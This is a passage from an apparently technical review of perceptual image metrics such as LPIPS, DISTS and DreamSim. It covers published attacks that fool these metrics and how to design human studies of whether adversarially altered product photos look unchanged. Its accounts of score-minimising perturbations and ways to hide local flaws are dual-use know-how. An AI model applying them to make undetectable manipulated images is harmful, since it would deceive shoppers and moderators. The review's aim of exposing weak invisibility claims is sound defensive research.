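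An image's resolution affects its LPIPS score because a network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so shrinking a photo puts more of the product under each filter. *Evaluating the Stability of Deep Image Quality Assessment* (2022) rescaled the images in five datasets and found that LPIPS agreed best with human judgments at between half and seven ninths of the original size, depending on the dataset. For the VGG version on TID2013, the choice of scale changed the rank correlation by 0.172, about three times the gap between LPIPS and SSIM in Ding and colleagues' test on the same dataset.

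When images are very small, effects at their borders can also bias LPIPS distances. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore enlarged 32- and 64-pixel images to 224 pixels before scoring them.

An LPIPS value of 0.05 from one paper can't be compared with 0.08 from another unless both used the same network, weights, input range and image size. If either paper omits any of these details, the safest solution is to score both sets of image files again with a single program.

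### Why no score marks the point of invisibility

Even with identical settings, there is no LPIPS value below which a change becomes invisible. In the forced-choice tests, people chose which of two versions was closer to the original, but did not report whether they could see the difference in either. Multiplying every weight by ten would make every score a hundred times larger without changing any choice between two versions. The human data therefore support the order of the scores much better than their size.

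Two images can have an LPIPS score of about 0.1 even when neither is an altered version of the other. In Lightning AI's example, which uses SqueezeNet, images made of unrelated random noise score about 0.10. That may be sensible as a measure of similarity, because two squares of random noise look rather alike to people, but it doesn't mean that one image is an almost unchanged copy of the other.

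Like SSIM, LPIPS averages over positions, which can hide a visible flaw. Suppose a perturbation adds a patch of coloured speckle to a shoe and changes nothing else. If the patch covers 1% of the grid positions and has an average local value of 0.5, the whole photo scores 0.005. Faint noise with a local value of 0.005 everywhere gives the same score, even though the speckle is obvious and the noisy photo may look untouched.

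Visibility also depends on things that LPIPS doesn't measure, such as screen size, viewing distance, the time available and whether the original is there to compare. Researchers could choose a cutoff for one set-up by showing people original and altered product photos and finding the score below which most of them say the two look the same. That cutoff would apply only to similar photos, changes and viewing conditions. The BAPPS answers are a poor substitute for this test, because people saw tiny patches for one second, while a shopper can zoom in on a product photo for as long as they like.

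One way to interpret an LPIPS score is to compare it with the scores of familiar changes to the same photo. If an altered photo scores 0.02 and the shop's normal JPEG compression scores 0.06 with the same program, the alteration is a smaller change than the compression by LPIPS's measure. It could still be visible, because adversarial noise looks different from JPEG damage.

### DISTS, DreamSim and newer metrics

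LPIPS compares features position by position, so it can heavily penalise two pieces of the same leather whose grain runs differently. Ding and colleagues designed DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) to avoid this. DISTS also uses VGG features, but compares each channel across the whole image with formulas modelled on SSIM. One term compares the channel's averages, which capture texture, and another uses the covariance between the two images, which captures whether the pattern occurs in the same places. DISTS also includes the original pixels as an extra layer, so two different images can't score exactly zero.

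The researchers fitted DISTS's weights to people's ratings of distorted versions of 81 photos, and at the same time trained it to give low distances to pairs of crops from the same texture. DISTS matched 68.9% of the judgements in BAPPS, against 69.2% for the VGG version of LPIPS, although only LPIPS was trained on BAPPS. On TID2013, DISTS's rank correlation was 0.83. It also tolerates small shifts, which is useful when a product has moved by a pixel. But because it compares statistics of the whole image, it can't map where a photo changed.

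DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines features from several networks and fits them to human judgements of AI-generated images. Those judgements make up the NIGHTS dataset, which according to *DiffSim* (2024) contains 20,019 sets of three images. The images in a set differ in larger ways than BAPPS patches do. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Synthetic-to-Real Style Transfer* (2026) lists pose, perspective and style among the differences DreamSim captures.

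This makes DreamSim better at judging whether two photos show much the same thing than at detecting faint noise. In *MS-GS* (2025), shifting an image by a few pixels barely changed its DreamSim score, while PSNR and SSIM fell steeply. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared pairs of crops from the same real texture with pairs of one real and one generated crop. DreamSim scored the real pairs as closer more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS.

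*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) describes LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR as suited to subtle low-level changes. It also mentions early evidence that DreamSim penalises flaws in prominent objects more than flaws in the background. DreamSim could therefore give a low score to noise in the plain white background of a product image, where nothing hides it.

*Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) compares these metrics and introduces a new model. The model represents each image as a range of possible impressions, because the same person may answer differently on another occasion, and predicts how people's choices will split. The comparison also used PieAPP, another dataset in which people had to choose between distorted images, with up to 40 answers per example. MILO is a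 lightweight metric from 2025.

| Metric | BAPPS, all | BAPPS, traditional distortions only | PieAPP | NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.3% | 57.3% | 58.4% | 56.9% |
| SSIM | 64.1% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| MILO | 63.4% | 61.4% | 61.6% | 62.1% |
| LPIPS | 66.2% | 71.4% | 64.0% | 74.5% |
| DISTS | 67.8% | 74.9% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| DreamSim | 68.3% | 77.1% | 71.9% | 95.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues' model | 68.8% | 79.0% | 71.0% | 85.9% |
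| Highest possible score | 79.7% | 85.8% | 76.6% | 100% |

The new model leads on BAPPS, and DreamSim leads on the other two datasets, but each had an advantage there because it was trained on similar data. MILO is newer than LPIPS but trails it on all three datasets.

LPIPS may deserve to rank higher than it does in the table. Zhao and colleagues averaged over all BAPPS examples, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over the six test sets. Averaging Zhang and colleagues' 2018 results for the AlexNet version over all examples gives about 69.4%, which is more than three points above the 66.2% in the table and slightly ahead of every other metric there. The gap is most likely due to different LPIPS settings.

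We can learn little about adversarial noise from the large gains on NIGHTS. When Zhao and colleagues trained their model on BAPPS, it worked almost as well on PieAPP but much worse on NIGHTS, which suggests that people judge small distortions differently from larger differences in content. Of the four columns, traditional distortions is the closest to faint noise on a product photo. The best result in that column is 79.0%, slightly below the 79.3% that the fine-tuned VGG version of LPIPS reached in 2018.

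## When a perceptual score is wrong about what people see

A perceptual metric can wrongly give a high score to a change that people don't notice, or a low score to one that they do. The second error matters more when judging a claim that an altered product photo looks unchanged, because it makes the claim seem better supported than it is. Most published attacks on metrics demonstrate the first error.

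### Small changes that reverse a metric's choice

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used BAPPS, the dataset in which people picked which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. They kept the 12,227 examples where all five people picked the same patch, then added a small calculated change to that patch until the metric scored the other one as closer.

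The table shows how often this worked when the metric had matched people's judgments beforehand. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 3.8 levels out of 255, and FGSM by at most 6.4. The one-pixel attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores, not its parameters. WaDIQaM-FR is a neural network trained to rate image quality.

| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by FGSM | Reversed by one pixel | Average PSNR of the PGD changes |
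|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 79.7% | 24% | 39% | 43% | 44.2 dB |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 70% | 18% | 44.6 dB |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 100% | 87% | 31% | 52.2 dB |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 64% | 82% | 46.8 dB |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 77% | 66% | 48.7 dB |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 27% | 67% | 41.2 dB |

Before any attack, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people more often than the other metrics did, but PGD reversed more than three quarters of its correct choices. DISTS was the most robust to PGD, but changing a single pixel reversed two thirds of its choices. Calling a metric robust is therefore not very informative without naming the attack.

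The percentages also depend on how far apart the two versions scored initially. On 768 × 768 photos from an image-compression contest, PGD reversed 99.7% of correct choices for LPIPS (AlexNet) and 80% for $L_2$. On 256 × 256 photos from PieAPP, where more than 85% of people had preferred one version, it reversed 73% and 6%. These percentages are more useful for comparing metrics on the same images than for estimating general failure rates.

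To control visibility, Ghildyal and Liu limited the size of the change, reported pixel distances and inspected the results themselves, but they did not test new viewers. Their PGD changes against LPIPS were probably hard to see, since they were fainter on average than the 42 dB at which Sen and colleagues' participants noticed PGD noise on a photo of a macaw. The changes against DISTS were close to that level. It is less certain that the one-pixel changes were hard to see. In the paper's example, the root mean square difference over the 4,096-pixel patch was 1.38 levels, so the changed pixel's three colour values must have moved by about 88 levels each. Even so, one odd pixel or faint noise would be unlikely to overturn a unanimous preference, so most of the reversals still look like errors.

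In another experiment, which is more worrying for claims of invisibility, Ghildyal and Liu altered the patch that everyone had rejected until LPIPS (AlexNet) scored it as the closer one. This worked on 60% of the examples, with an average root mean square change of 1.3 levels. The patch still had its original distortion, but it now scored better than the one people had found closer.

A second metric would have exposed most of the attacks that Ghildyal and Liu made on LPIPS (AlexNet). They first used stAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, and kept 2,726 patches after discarding larger changes and any that looked altered to them. When they scored the same images with other metrics, only 4% of SSIM's correct choices and 6% of DISTS's were also reversed. Adding 20 steps of PGD raised these figures to 26% and 33%, and the figure for the VGG version of LPIPS to 43%. On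 the larger PieAPP photos, 20 steps of PGD alone reversed 11% of the VGG version's correct choices and about 4% of SSIM's and DISTS's. However, these attacks were designed to raise a score, and changes that lower one may not carry over to other metrics to the same extent.

### Small flaws in large photos

SSIM and LPIPS average over the whole image, so the same local flaw affects the score less in a larger photo. Suppose an attack leaves a 20 × 20 pixel blotch on a shoe, with an average local LPIPS value of 0.5. A 64 × 64 crop around the blotch scores about 0.049, but the whole 224 × 224 photo scores 0.004. Wider white margins would lower the score further without making the blotch any harder to see.

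When a score averages over the whole image, concentrating the changes in one place may leave the score the same while making them easier to notice. This follows from the formulas, even if nobody is trying to exploit it, but an attacker who concentrates the changes benefits most. Averaging doesn't hide every small change, since changing one pixel was enough to reverse most of LPIPS's choices on BAPPS. But those patches have only a twelfth of the area of a 224 × 224 photo, so each pixel has more weight in the average.

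If a score rises sharply when both photos are cropped to the product, that suggests the full-photo score is wrong about what people see. Reporting the highest score over a set of crops solves most of this problem, even for metrics such as DISTS that can't map where a photo changed.

### Changes unlike those in the training data

BAPPS contains no adversarial perturbations, so its human answers tie LPIPS to what people see only for ordinary distortions. An attacker can change the pixels in many other ways.

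Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, measured how unevenly LPIPS responds to different patterns of change. For a very small change $v$ to a photo $x$, the score is approximately

$$d(x, x+v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^T H v$$

where the matrix $H$ records how sensitive the score is to each pattern. On ten small photos, LPIPS was on average about 112 million times as sensitive to the pattern that affected it most as to the one that affected it least. Because the score grows with the square of the change, a change in the least sensitive pattern can be about 10,600 times as large ($\sqrt{112{,}000{,}000}$) for the same score. The approximation fails long before changes become that large, and many of the insensitive patterns may be hard for people to see too. But ordinary noise mixes sensitive and insensitive patterns, so tests with ordinary noise rarely reveal the extremes. An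 attacker can search for them.

Researchers can collect the missing human data. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used the same-or-different task from Zhang and colleagues to show people about 2,800 pairs of photos, each an original and an adversarially altered version. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths, and the researchers collected about 14,000 answers. Viewers called only 4.1% of the identical control pairs different, so they were paying attention.

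For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with how often people answered "different". With AlexNet, the correlation was 0.94. This is the best evidence for using LPIPS on adversarial changes, and it shows that the score can put whole groups of attacks in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence for single photos, because averages can line up well even when the metric often misjudges individual images. The researchers also made each change against a classifier trained to resist that attack, and such changes can look different from the noise that works on an ordinary feature extractor.

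An assessor should be suspicious if a paper defends its choice of metric only by saying that the metric agrees with human judgments on BAPPS. The paper should also include human judgments of at least a sample of photos altered by the same attack.

### When the metric and the recommender share features

LPIPS and visual recommenders often both extract features with classifiers trained on the same collection of photos, ImageNet. Networks with similar training tend to respond to the same perturbations, so the error in an LPIPS score may depend on which network the attacker targeted.

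When a perceptual score is wrong, it is usually too high. An attack that moves the extractor's features a long way may also move the features behind LPIPS, whether or not the photo looks different. Kettunen and colleagues searched for small pixel changes that raised LPIPS as much as possible. With VGG, the LPIPS distance between the altered photo and its original was 3.1 times the average distance between two different photos in their collection.

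In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) ran a similar attack on ImageNet photos with a limit of 0.05 per pixel value, or about 13 levels. Nearly all the altered photos scored above 0.5, although the researchers described the changes as nearly imperceptible. The limit is about three times the level at which the median participant in Sen and colleagues' study noticed FGSM noise, so that description is doubtful and some of the high scores may have been right.

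Ghazanfari and colleagues also treated 0.5 as the score above which people can see a difference, and credited this threshold to Laidlaw and colleagues. But Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of LPIPS without fitted weights and took the square root of the total. Their 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 before the square root, and applying the usual fitted weights would change it again, so the threshold doesn't carry over to ordinary LPIPS scores.

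A score that is too high can distort comparisons between attacks, although it doesn't strengthen a claim that the changes are invisible. If one attack targets VGG and another targets a different network, VGG-based LPIPS may make the second look stealthier even when people can't tell the two attacks' images apart. appliedAI's comparison of VGG-based and AlexNet-based LPIPS suggests that this effect can be large.

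The shared features can also help the attacker if a visible pattern barely changes them in either network. Two neural metrics might then both give a low score for the same reason, so their agreement would add little evidence that people can't see the pattern. A large change in the LPIPS score when its network is swapped suggests the score may be unreliable. It is best to use a network that played no part in the attack and to report PSNR and SSIM too, since neither relies on learned features.

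### When the attacker has already minimised the score

An attacker can include LPIPS in the optimisation, either by penalising high scores or by setting a limit on the score. A low score then shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether it removed visible differences or replaced them with patterns that the metric underrates.

Kettunen and colleagues showed that LPIPS can assign a small distance to two images that look very different. They measured the LPIPS distance between a photo and a slightly noisy copy of it. They then altered the photo to bring it closer to a completely different picture, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no greater than the noisy copy's. Over 30 photos, the altered images were about 16 times as far from the originals in $L_2$ as the noisy copies were, and the published examples look wildly different from the originals.

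A simple pixel distance would have exposed all of these images. The attack also had no limit on how much each pixel could change, so the experiment doesn't show that someone limited to changing each pixel by at most 4 could hide an obvious alteration. The closest evidence under such a limit is that Ghildyal and Liu lowered the scores of visibly distorted patches.

Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS as a limit in attacks on image classifiers. Their attacks search for an image that a classifier mislabels while its LPIPS distance from the original stays below a set value. In self-bounded attacks, the network under attack also supplies the LPIPS features. In externally bounded attacks, another network supplies them. The stronger of their two attacks, bounded by AlexNet, reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained to resist such attacks to 2.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The human study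 included images from both attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues found LPIPS a good guide to visibility, while Kettunen and colleagues found that it could miss a change of subject, but their attacks had different goals. Kettunen and colleagues sought images that looked different, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues sought only a wrong label. An attack on a recommender is more like the second case. It is therefore reasonable to use LPIPS to limit how visibly an attack changes an image, but LPIPS is a poor way to prove afterwards that people can't see the change.

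The clearest sign that a perceptual metric was used to make the images is that it appears in the attack's objective. Scores that bunch just below a round number such as 0.05 also suggest that the attack kept the score under a limit. A milder version of the problem arises when someone makes many altered versions of a photo and publishes the one with the lowest score. In all of these cases, evidence that the images look unchanged should come from a measure that wasn't used to make or choose them, and ultimately from viewers.

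### Metrics designed to withstand attack

Researchers have responded with metrics that are harder to manipulate. Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many random versions of the two images. Each version shifts, flips, shrinks, darkens and recolours both images in the same way. E-LPIPS also compares more layers than LPIPS does, including the pixels themselves, and switches off a random 1% of the network's values. Even if the metric misses a pattern in one version, it is unlikely to miss it in all of them.

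When the researchers repeated their attack with full knowledge of these random steps, the images moved only 3.0 times as far as the noisy copies, instead of 16 times. Agreement with people on BAPPS was 69.2%, between the VGG version of LPIPS (68.7%) and the SqueezeNet version (70.1%), so the protection reduced accuracy little, if at all. One run with the protection takes about 10% longer than LPIPS, and Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 runs for a precise score.

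Ghildyal and Liu's results for E-LPIPS are less encouraging. Their stAdv images, made to attack ordinary LPIPS, reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct choices but only 6% of those made by the VGG version of LPIPS, on which E-LPIPS is based. When they added 20 steps of PGD, E-LPIPS did better than the VGG version, with 33% of its correct choices reversed compared with 43%. On the larger PieAPP photos, PGD alone reversed only 1.4% of E-LPIPS's correct choices.

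Ghazanfari and colleagues made R-LPIPS by refitting LPIPS to the BAPPS answers while an adversarial attack altered one of the two distorted patches at each step. On unaltered patches, R-LPIPS had an average agreement with people of 69.2% over the six BAPPS test sets, against 69.8% for LPIPS. Most of the loss was on traditional distortions, where agreement fell from 74.6% to 70.9%. That category matters here because it is the closest to faint noise. When PGD altered one patch by up to 8 levels, R-LPIPS did slightly better than LPIPS, with average agreement of 62.4% against 59.9%.

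*LipSim* comes with a mathematical guarantee. Its feature extractor $f$ is built so that the features can never move further than the pixels do:

$$\| f(x) - f(x+\delta) \|_2 \le \| \delta \|_2$$

The program scales the features to length 1 and scores two images by one minus the cosine of the angle between their features. Adding $\delta$ to one image therefore can't change the score by more than $\|\delta\|_2$, whatever method the attacker uses.

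The guarantee covers only tiny changes. With a budget of 4, the $L_2$ distance on a 224 × 224 photo can reach 6.1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. LipSim's score can't exceed 2, so the guarantee adds no limit at that distance. The paper also reports the share of human choices on NIGHTS, the collection behind DreamSim, that LipSim is certain to match after any change of a given size. For one version, the share was 66% at an $L_2$ distance of 0.14 and 23% at 0.42. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photo, 0.42 is less than a third of a level per value. Without an attack, the same version matched 83% of the choices and DreamSim matched 96%, so the guarantee lowers agreement by about 13 percentage points.

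LipSim resists actual attacks at larger distances than its guarantee covers. At an $L_2$ distance of 2, an attack cut DreamSim's agreement with human judgments from 96% to 1%, while a version of LipSim with slightly better accuracy without an attack fell from 86% to 72%.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They trained it further on photos that an attack had altered by up to 4 levels, until its features for each altered photo stayed close to the original CLIP's features for the clean photo. They then compared several metrics by attacking each in the same way, changing the reference image by up to 4 levels to make the metric pick the wrong version.

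| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, one of three versions | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, also fitted to NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

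These BAPPS figures can be compared only with each other, because R-LPIPS averages 69.2% in its own paper and 72.8% here. Robust training made CLIP's judgments match people's more often even without an attack, so it doesn't obviously reduce accuracy. When fitted to NIGHTS, robust CLIP scores only about one point below DreamSim on that dataset. But BAPPS is more relevant to faint noise, and there the attack still made robust CLIP choose wrongly about 70% of the time.

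A metric that is hard to manipulate isn't necessarily good at detecting visible changes. Croce and colleagues trained robust CLIP to give nearly the same features to a photo and a version altered by up to 4 levels, whether or not people can tell them apart. A low score for changes this small may therefore reflect the training rather than what people see. They also cite evidence that robust networks rely more on shape than on texture, so robust CLIP may understate noise on a plain background, which is a change in texture.

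LipSim's guarantee has the same gap, because it sets an upper limit on the score for a small change but no lower limit. A metric that scored every pair of images as zero would satisfy it.

Ghazanfari and colleagues' attacks suggest that the gap can matter. They altered small photos, limiting the changes to a score of 0.5 on LPIPS and then on R-LPIPS. Under one attack, a classifier trained to resist LPIPS-limited changes was right 26.6% of the time with the LPIPS limit but only 4.3% with the R-LPIPS limit. This is probably because R-LPIPS gives adversarial noise lower scores, so the same limit allows more noise. Ghazanfari and colleagues described the changes as invisible but did not test this with viewers.

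Robust metrics are useful for recognising that an altered photo still shows the same product. For judging visibility, E-LPIPS has the most relevant evidence, because Kettunen and colleagues tested whether an obviously different image could keep a low score. Anyone relying on a robust metric should also score some photos that have clearly visible noise. If the scores stay low, the metric can't support a claim that an alteration is invisible.

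| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging hides a small flaw | The score rises sharply when both photos are cropped to the product | Score several crops and report the highest |
| The change is unlike the training data | The only support for the metric is its agreement with people on BAPPS or a similar collection | Collect human answers about photos altered by the same attack |
| The metric shares features with the model under attack | The score changes a lot when the metric uses another network | Use a network that played no part in the attack, and add PSNR and SSIM |
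| The attacker minimised the score | The attack's objective includes the metric, or scores bunch just below a limit | Use a measure that the attacker did not optimise, then test with people |
| Training made the metric insensitive to small changes | Every photo within the budget gets a low score | Add plainly visible noise within the same budget and see whether the score rises |

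## Testing with people whether a change is visible

A study with viewers can settle what a perceptual metric can't, but it answers only the question that the researchers put to them. Papers on adversarial images often run four questions together:

- Can people tell the altered photo from the original when they see both?
- Can they pick out the altered photo when they see it alone?
- Does it look like a natural photo of good quality?
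- Does it change what they choose?

Comparing both photos side by side is the hardest test for an attacker to pass because it gives people the most information. If people can't tell the photos apart even with plenty of time and the ability to zoom in, they can't spot the altered one alone, and the alteration can't change their choices. But a moderator checking a new listing has no original to compare it with, and may miss a change that is obvious side by side. A shopper may notice faint grain in a photo of a shoe, think the photo is fine and buy the shoe anyway.

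| Question | Design | What the viewer does | Expected result if the change is invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Forced choice | Picks the altered photo from a pair | 50% correct |
| Side by side | Same-or-different | Says whether two photos are identical | "Different" equally often for altered and identical pairs |
| Alone | Single-image detection | Says whether one photo is altered | "Altered" equally often for altered photos and originals |
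| Natural look | Quality rating | Scores a photo, often from 1 to 5 | The same average score for both |
| Effect on choices | Choice or click task | Chooses between products, or shops as usual | The same choices with either photo |

Quality ratings are the easiest results to misread, because a photo can score well and still look altered. In *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020), ten volunteers saw each altered photo beside its original for two seconds and then rated it. A score of 4 out of 5 meant good quality with slight distortion.

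### The just-noticeable difference and d′

The just-noticeable difference (JND) is the size at which people begin to notice a change. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) describes it as the boundary where distortions become just perceptible, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) as the largest change that people can't perceive. Viewers have no such sharp boundary. They notice stronger changes more often, so researchers have to choose a level of accuracy as the threshold, commonly 75% correct in a forced-choice test. If viewers either see the difference or guess, 75% correct means they saw it half the time, so people may notice a change "below the JND" quite often.

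The term can also refer to a prediction. The watermarking work uses a JND map, which applies a formula to estimate how much each pixel can change without being noticed, given the brightness and contrast around it. A perturbation that stays within the map's limits has satisfied another metric, but people may not have checked whether they can see it.

In single-image detection, a viewer who calls every photo altered will catch every alteration. The share of altered photos that people flag therefore means little without the share of originals that they flag by mistake. The sensitivity measure d′ ("d prime") combines the two:

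$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of altered photos that viewers call altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of originals they call altered. The function $z$ turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In the underlying model, a viewer's impression of how altered a photo looks varies from one look to the next. d′ is the gap between the average impressions of altered photos and originals, in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, viewers can't tell them apart. For a forced-choice test with a share $p$ correct, $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(p)$, so 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

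*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports both rates. Eight people looked at single photos, 50 unaltered and 50 from each of four attacks on image classifiers, and judged each one original or modified. They called 91.5% of the unaltered photos original, which is the right baseline for the attacks. For DiffAttack, which alters photos with the help of an image generator, the rate was 57%. Comparing that with the 50% the paper gives as the chance level would make DiffAttack's changes seem invisible. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, treating the eight viewers as a single person.

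| Photos | Called "modified" | d′ | Equivalent forced-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8.5% | | |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 1.2 | 80% |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 2.2 | 94% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 81.0% | 2.3 | 94% |
| P2FA | 88.5% | 2.6 | 97% |

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that viewers flagged 42% of the altered photos at ε = 16 and concludes that the other 58% pass the human check. But how well viewers detected the changes also depends on the false-alarm rate. A rate of 8.5% would give a d′ of about 1.2, the same as for DiffAttack, while a rate of 42% would give a d′ of 0. At ε = 8 viewers flagged 27.4%, but they also did worse on the unaltered photos, so mistaken suspicion probably accounts for part of that figure.

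In a second test from the same paper, ten people saw 40 photos, ten from each of four attacks. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. People picked 84% of the photos from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because each person had to pick half the photos, these shares had to average 50% however visible the changes were. The shares rank the attacks by visibility, but the 30% doesn't measure how often people would notice that those photos were altered.

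Letting viewers answer that both images look the same causes a similar problem. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) allowed that answer when it tested altered photos of faces in pairs. Viewers picked the altered photo 35% of the time at ε = 4, which the paper calls chance level. They were guessing if they picked the wrong photo equally often, but if nearly all the other answers were "the same", they had seen the difference in about a third of the pairs. At ε = 8 they were right 60.8% of the time and so wrong at most 39.2% of the time. Assuming that guesses split evenly, they saw the difference in at least a fifth of the pairs.

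*IAP* (2025) compared two kinds of adversarial patch, which change only one area of a photo. Its 28 viewers, all with a background in machine learning, saw pairs of photos and could pick the altered one or answer that both looked clean. They found the altered photo in 94.5% of pairs for one kind of patch, which shows that they understood the task, and in 4.2% for the new kind. The 4.2% may be too low, because people who have just seen obvious patches may call fainter ones clean. A forced choice would have made viewers guess, and people's guesses can reflect differences they aren't confident enough to report.

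### Setting up the test

The test should show the photo as the shop does, first at the size of a search result and then at the largest size a shopper can open. Enlarging a photo usually makes fine noise easier to see, and shrinking it can erase the noise. If shoppers can zoom in but participants can't, the result applies only to the unzoomed photo.

Viewing times in published studies range from 63 milliseconds to unlimited. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) showed each image for two seconds and then gave people ten seconds to score its artefacts from 1 to 5. Two seconds may be longer than someone scrolling through search results would look at an image, but it is too short to support a claim that people can't see the change at all.

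That study used one room and one 27-inch monitor, so another team could repeat it closely. Online studies reach more people but give up some of this control. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most careful recent online study. It excluded people who weren't using a desktop computer, but screen resolution still varied. Many shoppers use phones, so a study of product photos should include phones and report the phone results separately.

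Whether to train viewers depends on whom they represent. Ordinary shoppers don't know what adversarial noise looks like, but moderators might, so viewers who represent moderators should first see examples from the same attack. Fazlija and colleagues wanted people to understand the task without learning what any one attack looks like, so they made their practice images by hand in a photo editor. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people who saw examples at ε = 8 and ε = 1 before they started. Each person then judged ten photos in five versions (unaltered and at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8). After seeing one or two versions of a photo, they could compare the rest from memory, so this was partly a side-by-side test.

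Every design needs unaltered photos, because people distrust real photos too. Fazlija and colleagues' participants rated single photos from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). In the six main experiments, unaltered photos averaged between 0.6 and 1.0. The two lowest averages came from the experiments where the altered photos were hardest to tell from real ones, so each study needs its own unaltered photos for comparison. It also needs some plainly altered photos to check that viewers can do the task on their screens.

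Inattentive viewers guess, which makes a visible change look invisible. Researchers who claim a change is invisible therefore have a reason to be lax about attention checks. Fazlija and colleagues used six checks, three with badly damaged photos and three with pictures containing a written instruction to pick a certain answer, and dropped anyone who failed two. They also tested colour vision and understanding of the task beforehand. They kept 346 of the 599 people invited. Such checks need clear answers, because a check that relies on faint noise would remove people for not seeing it.

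Researchers should also break down the results by photo. An average of 52% correct could mean that the change is nearly invisible in every photo, or that it is invisible in 96 photos out of 100 and obvious in the other four. The second is quite plausible for product photos, because noise shows more on flat areas than on textured ones. But with few answers per photo, some photos will stand out by luck. If 20 people judge each of 100 photos by guessing, about two photos will get 15 or more correct answers. Researchers should therefore use new viewers to retest any photos that stand out.

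### How many answers a claim needs

Suppose 100 people each look at an altered photo and nobody reports anything odd. The true detection rate could still be above zero. The highest rate $p$ that would produce 100 misses in a row at least 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.03$$

If participants detect no change in 100 trials, the 95% upper bound on the detection rate is about 3%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no detections.

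Forced-choice tests need more trials than people tend to expect, because half the answers are right by luck. To tell a true rate of 55% correct from 50%, with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, the number of trials is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 620$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of success. If viewers either see the difference or guess, a rate of 55% correct means they saw it on 10% of trials. With only 100 trials, even exactly 50 correct answers can't rule out a true rate of 58%, which would mean viewers saw the difference on 16% of trials.

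Both calculations assume independent trials. But answers from the same person tend to be similar, as do answers about the same photo. Some people have sharper eyes or better screens, for example. A standard correction for similarity between one viewer's answers multiplies the number of trials needed by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per viewer and $\rho$ is the correlation between that viewer's answers. With 31 trials per viewer and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.5, so the study needs 1,550 trials instead of 620, or 50 viewers instead of 20. Similarity between answers about the same photo raises the number further. Fazlija and colleagues accounted for both with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much viewers and photos vary and allows for that variation when comparing the averages.

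A study that is too small will often find no significant difference, which researchers may then report as proof that the change is invisible. Fazlija and colleagues warn against this and use an equivalence test instead. In such a test, researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would still consider negligible, and they can claim equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. For a forced-choice test, the margin might be 55% correct. If the true rate is 50%, showing that it is below 55% takes about 620 independent trials.

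Fazlija and colleagues set their margin at 0.2 points on the five-point scale. They tested six attacks on image classifiers, three that recolour photos and three that use image generators. All six failed, with the altered photos scoring between 1.1 and 2.7 points below the real ones. A seventh attack, tested later, also failed, with a gap of 1.0 points. These attacks have no pixel budget, and they had to fool a classifier trained to resist changes of up to ε = 4, so the result is weak evidence about a perturbation of 4 or 8 levels against an ordinary feature extractor. Still, earlier work had presented such attacks as imperceptible, which is a reason to be wary of similar claims that haven't been tested.

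### Rated visibility against metric scores

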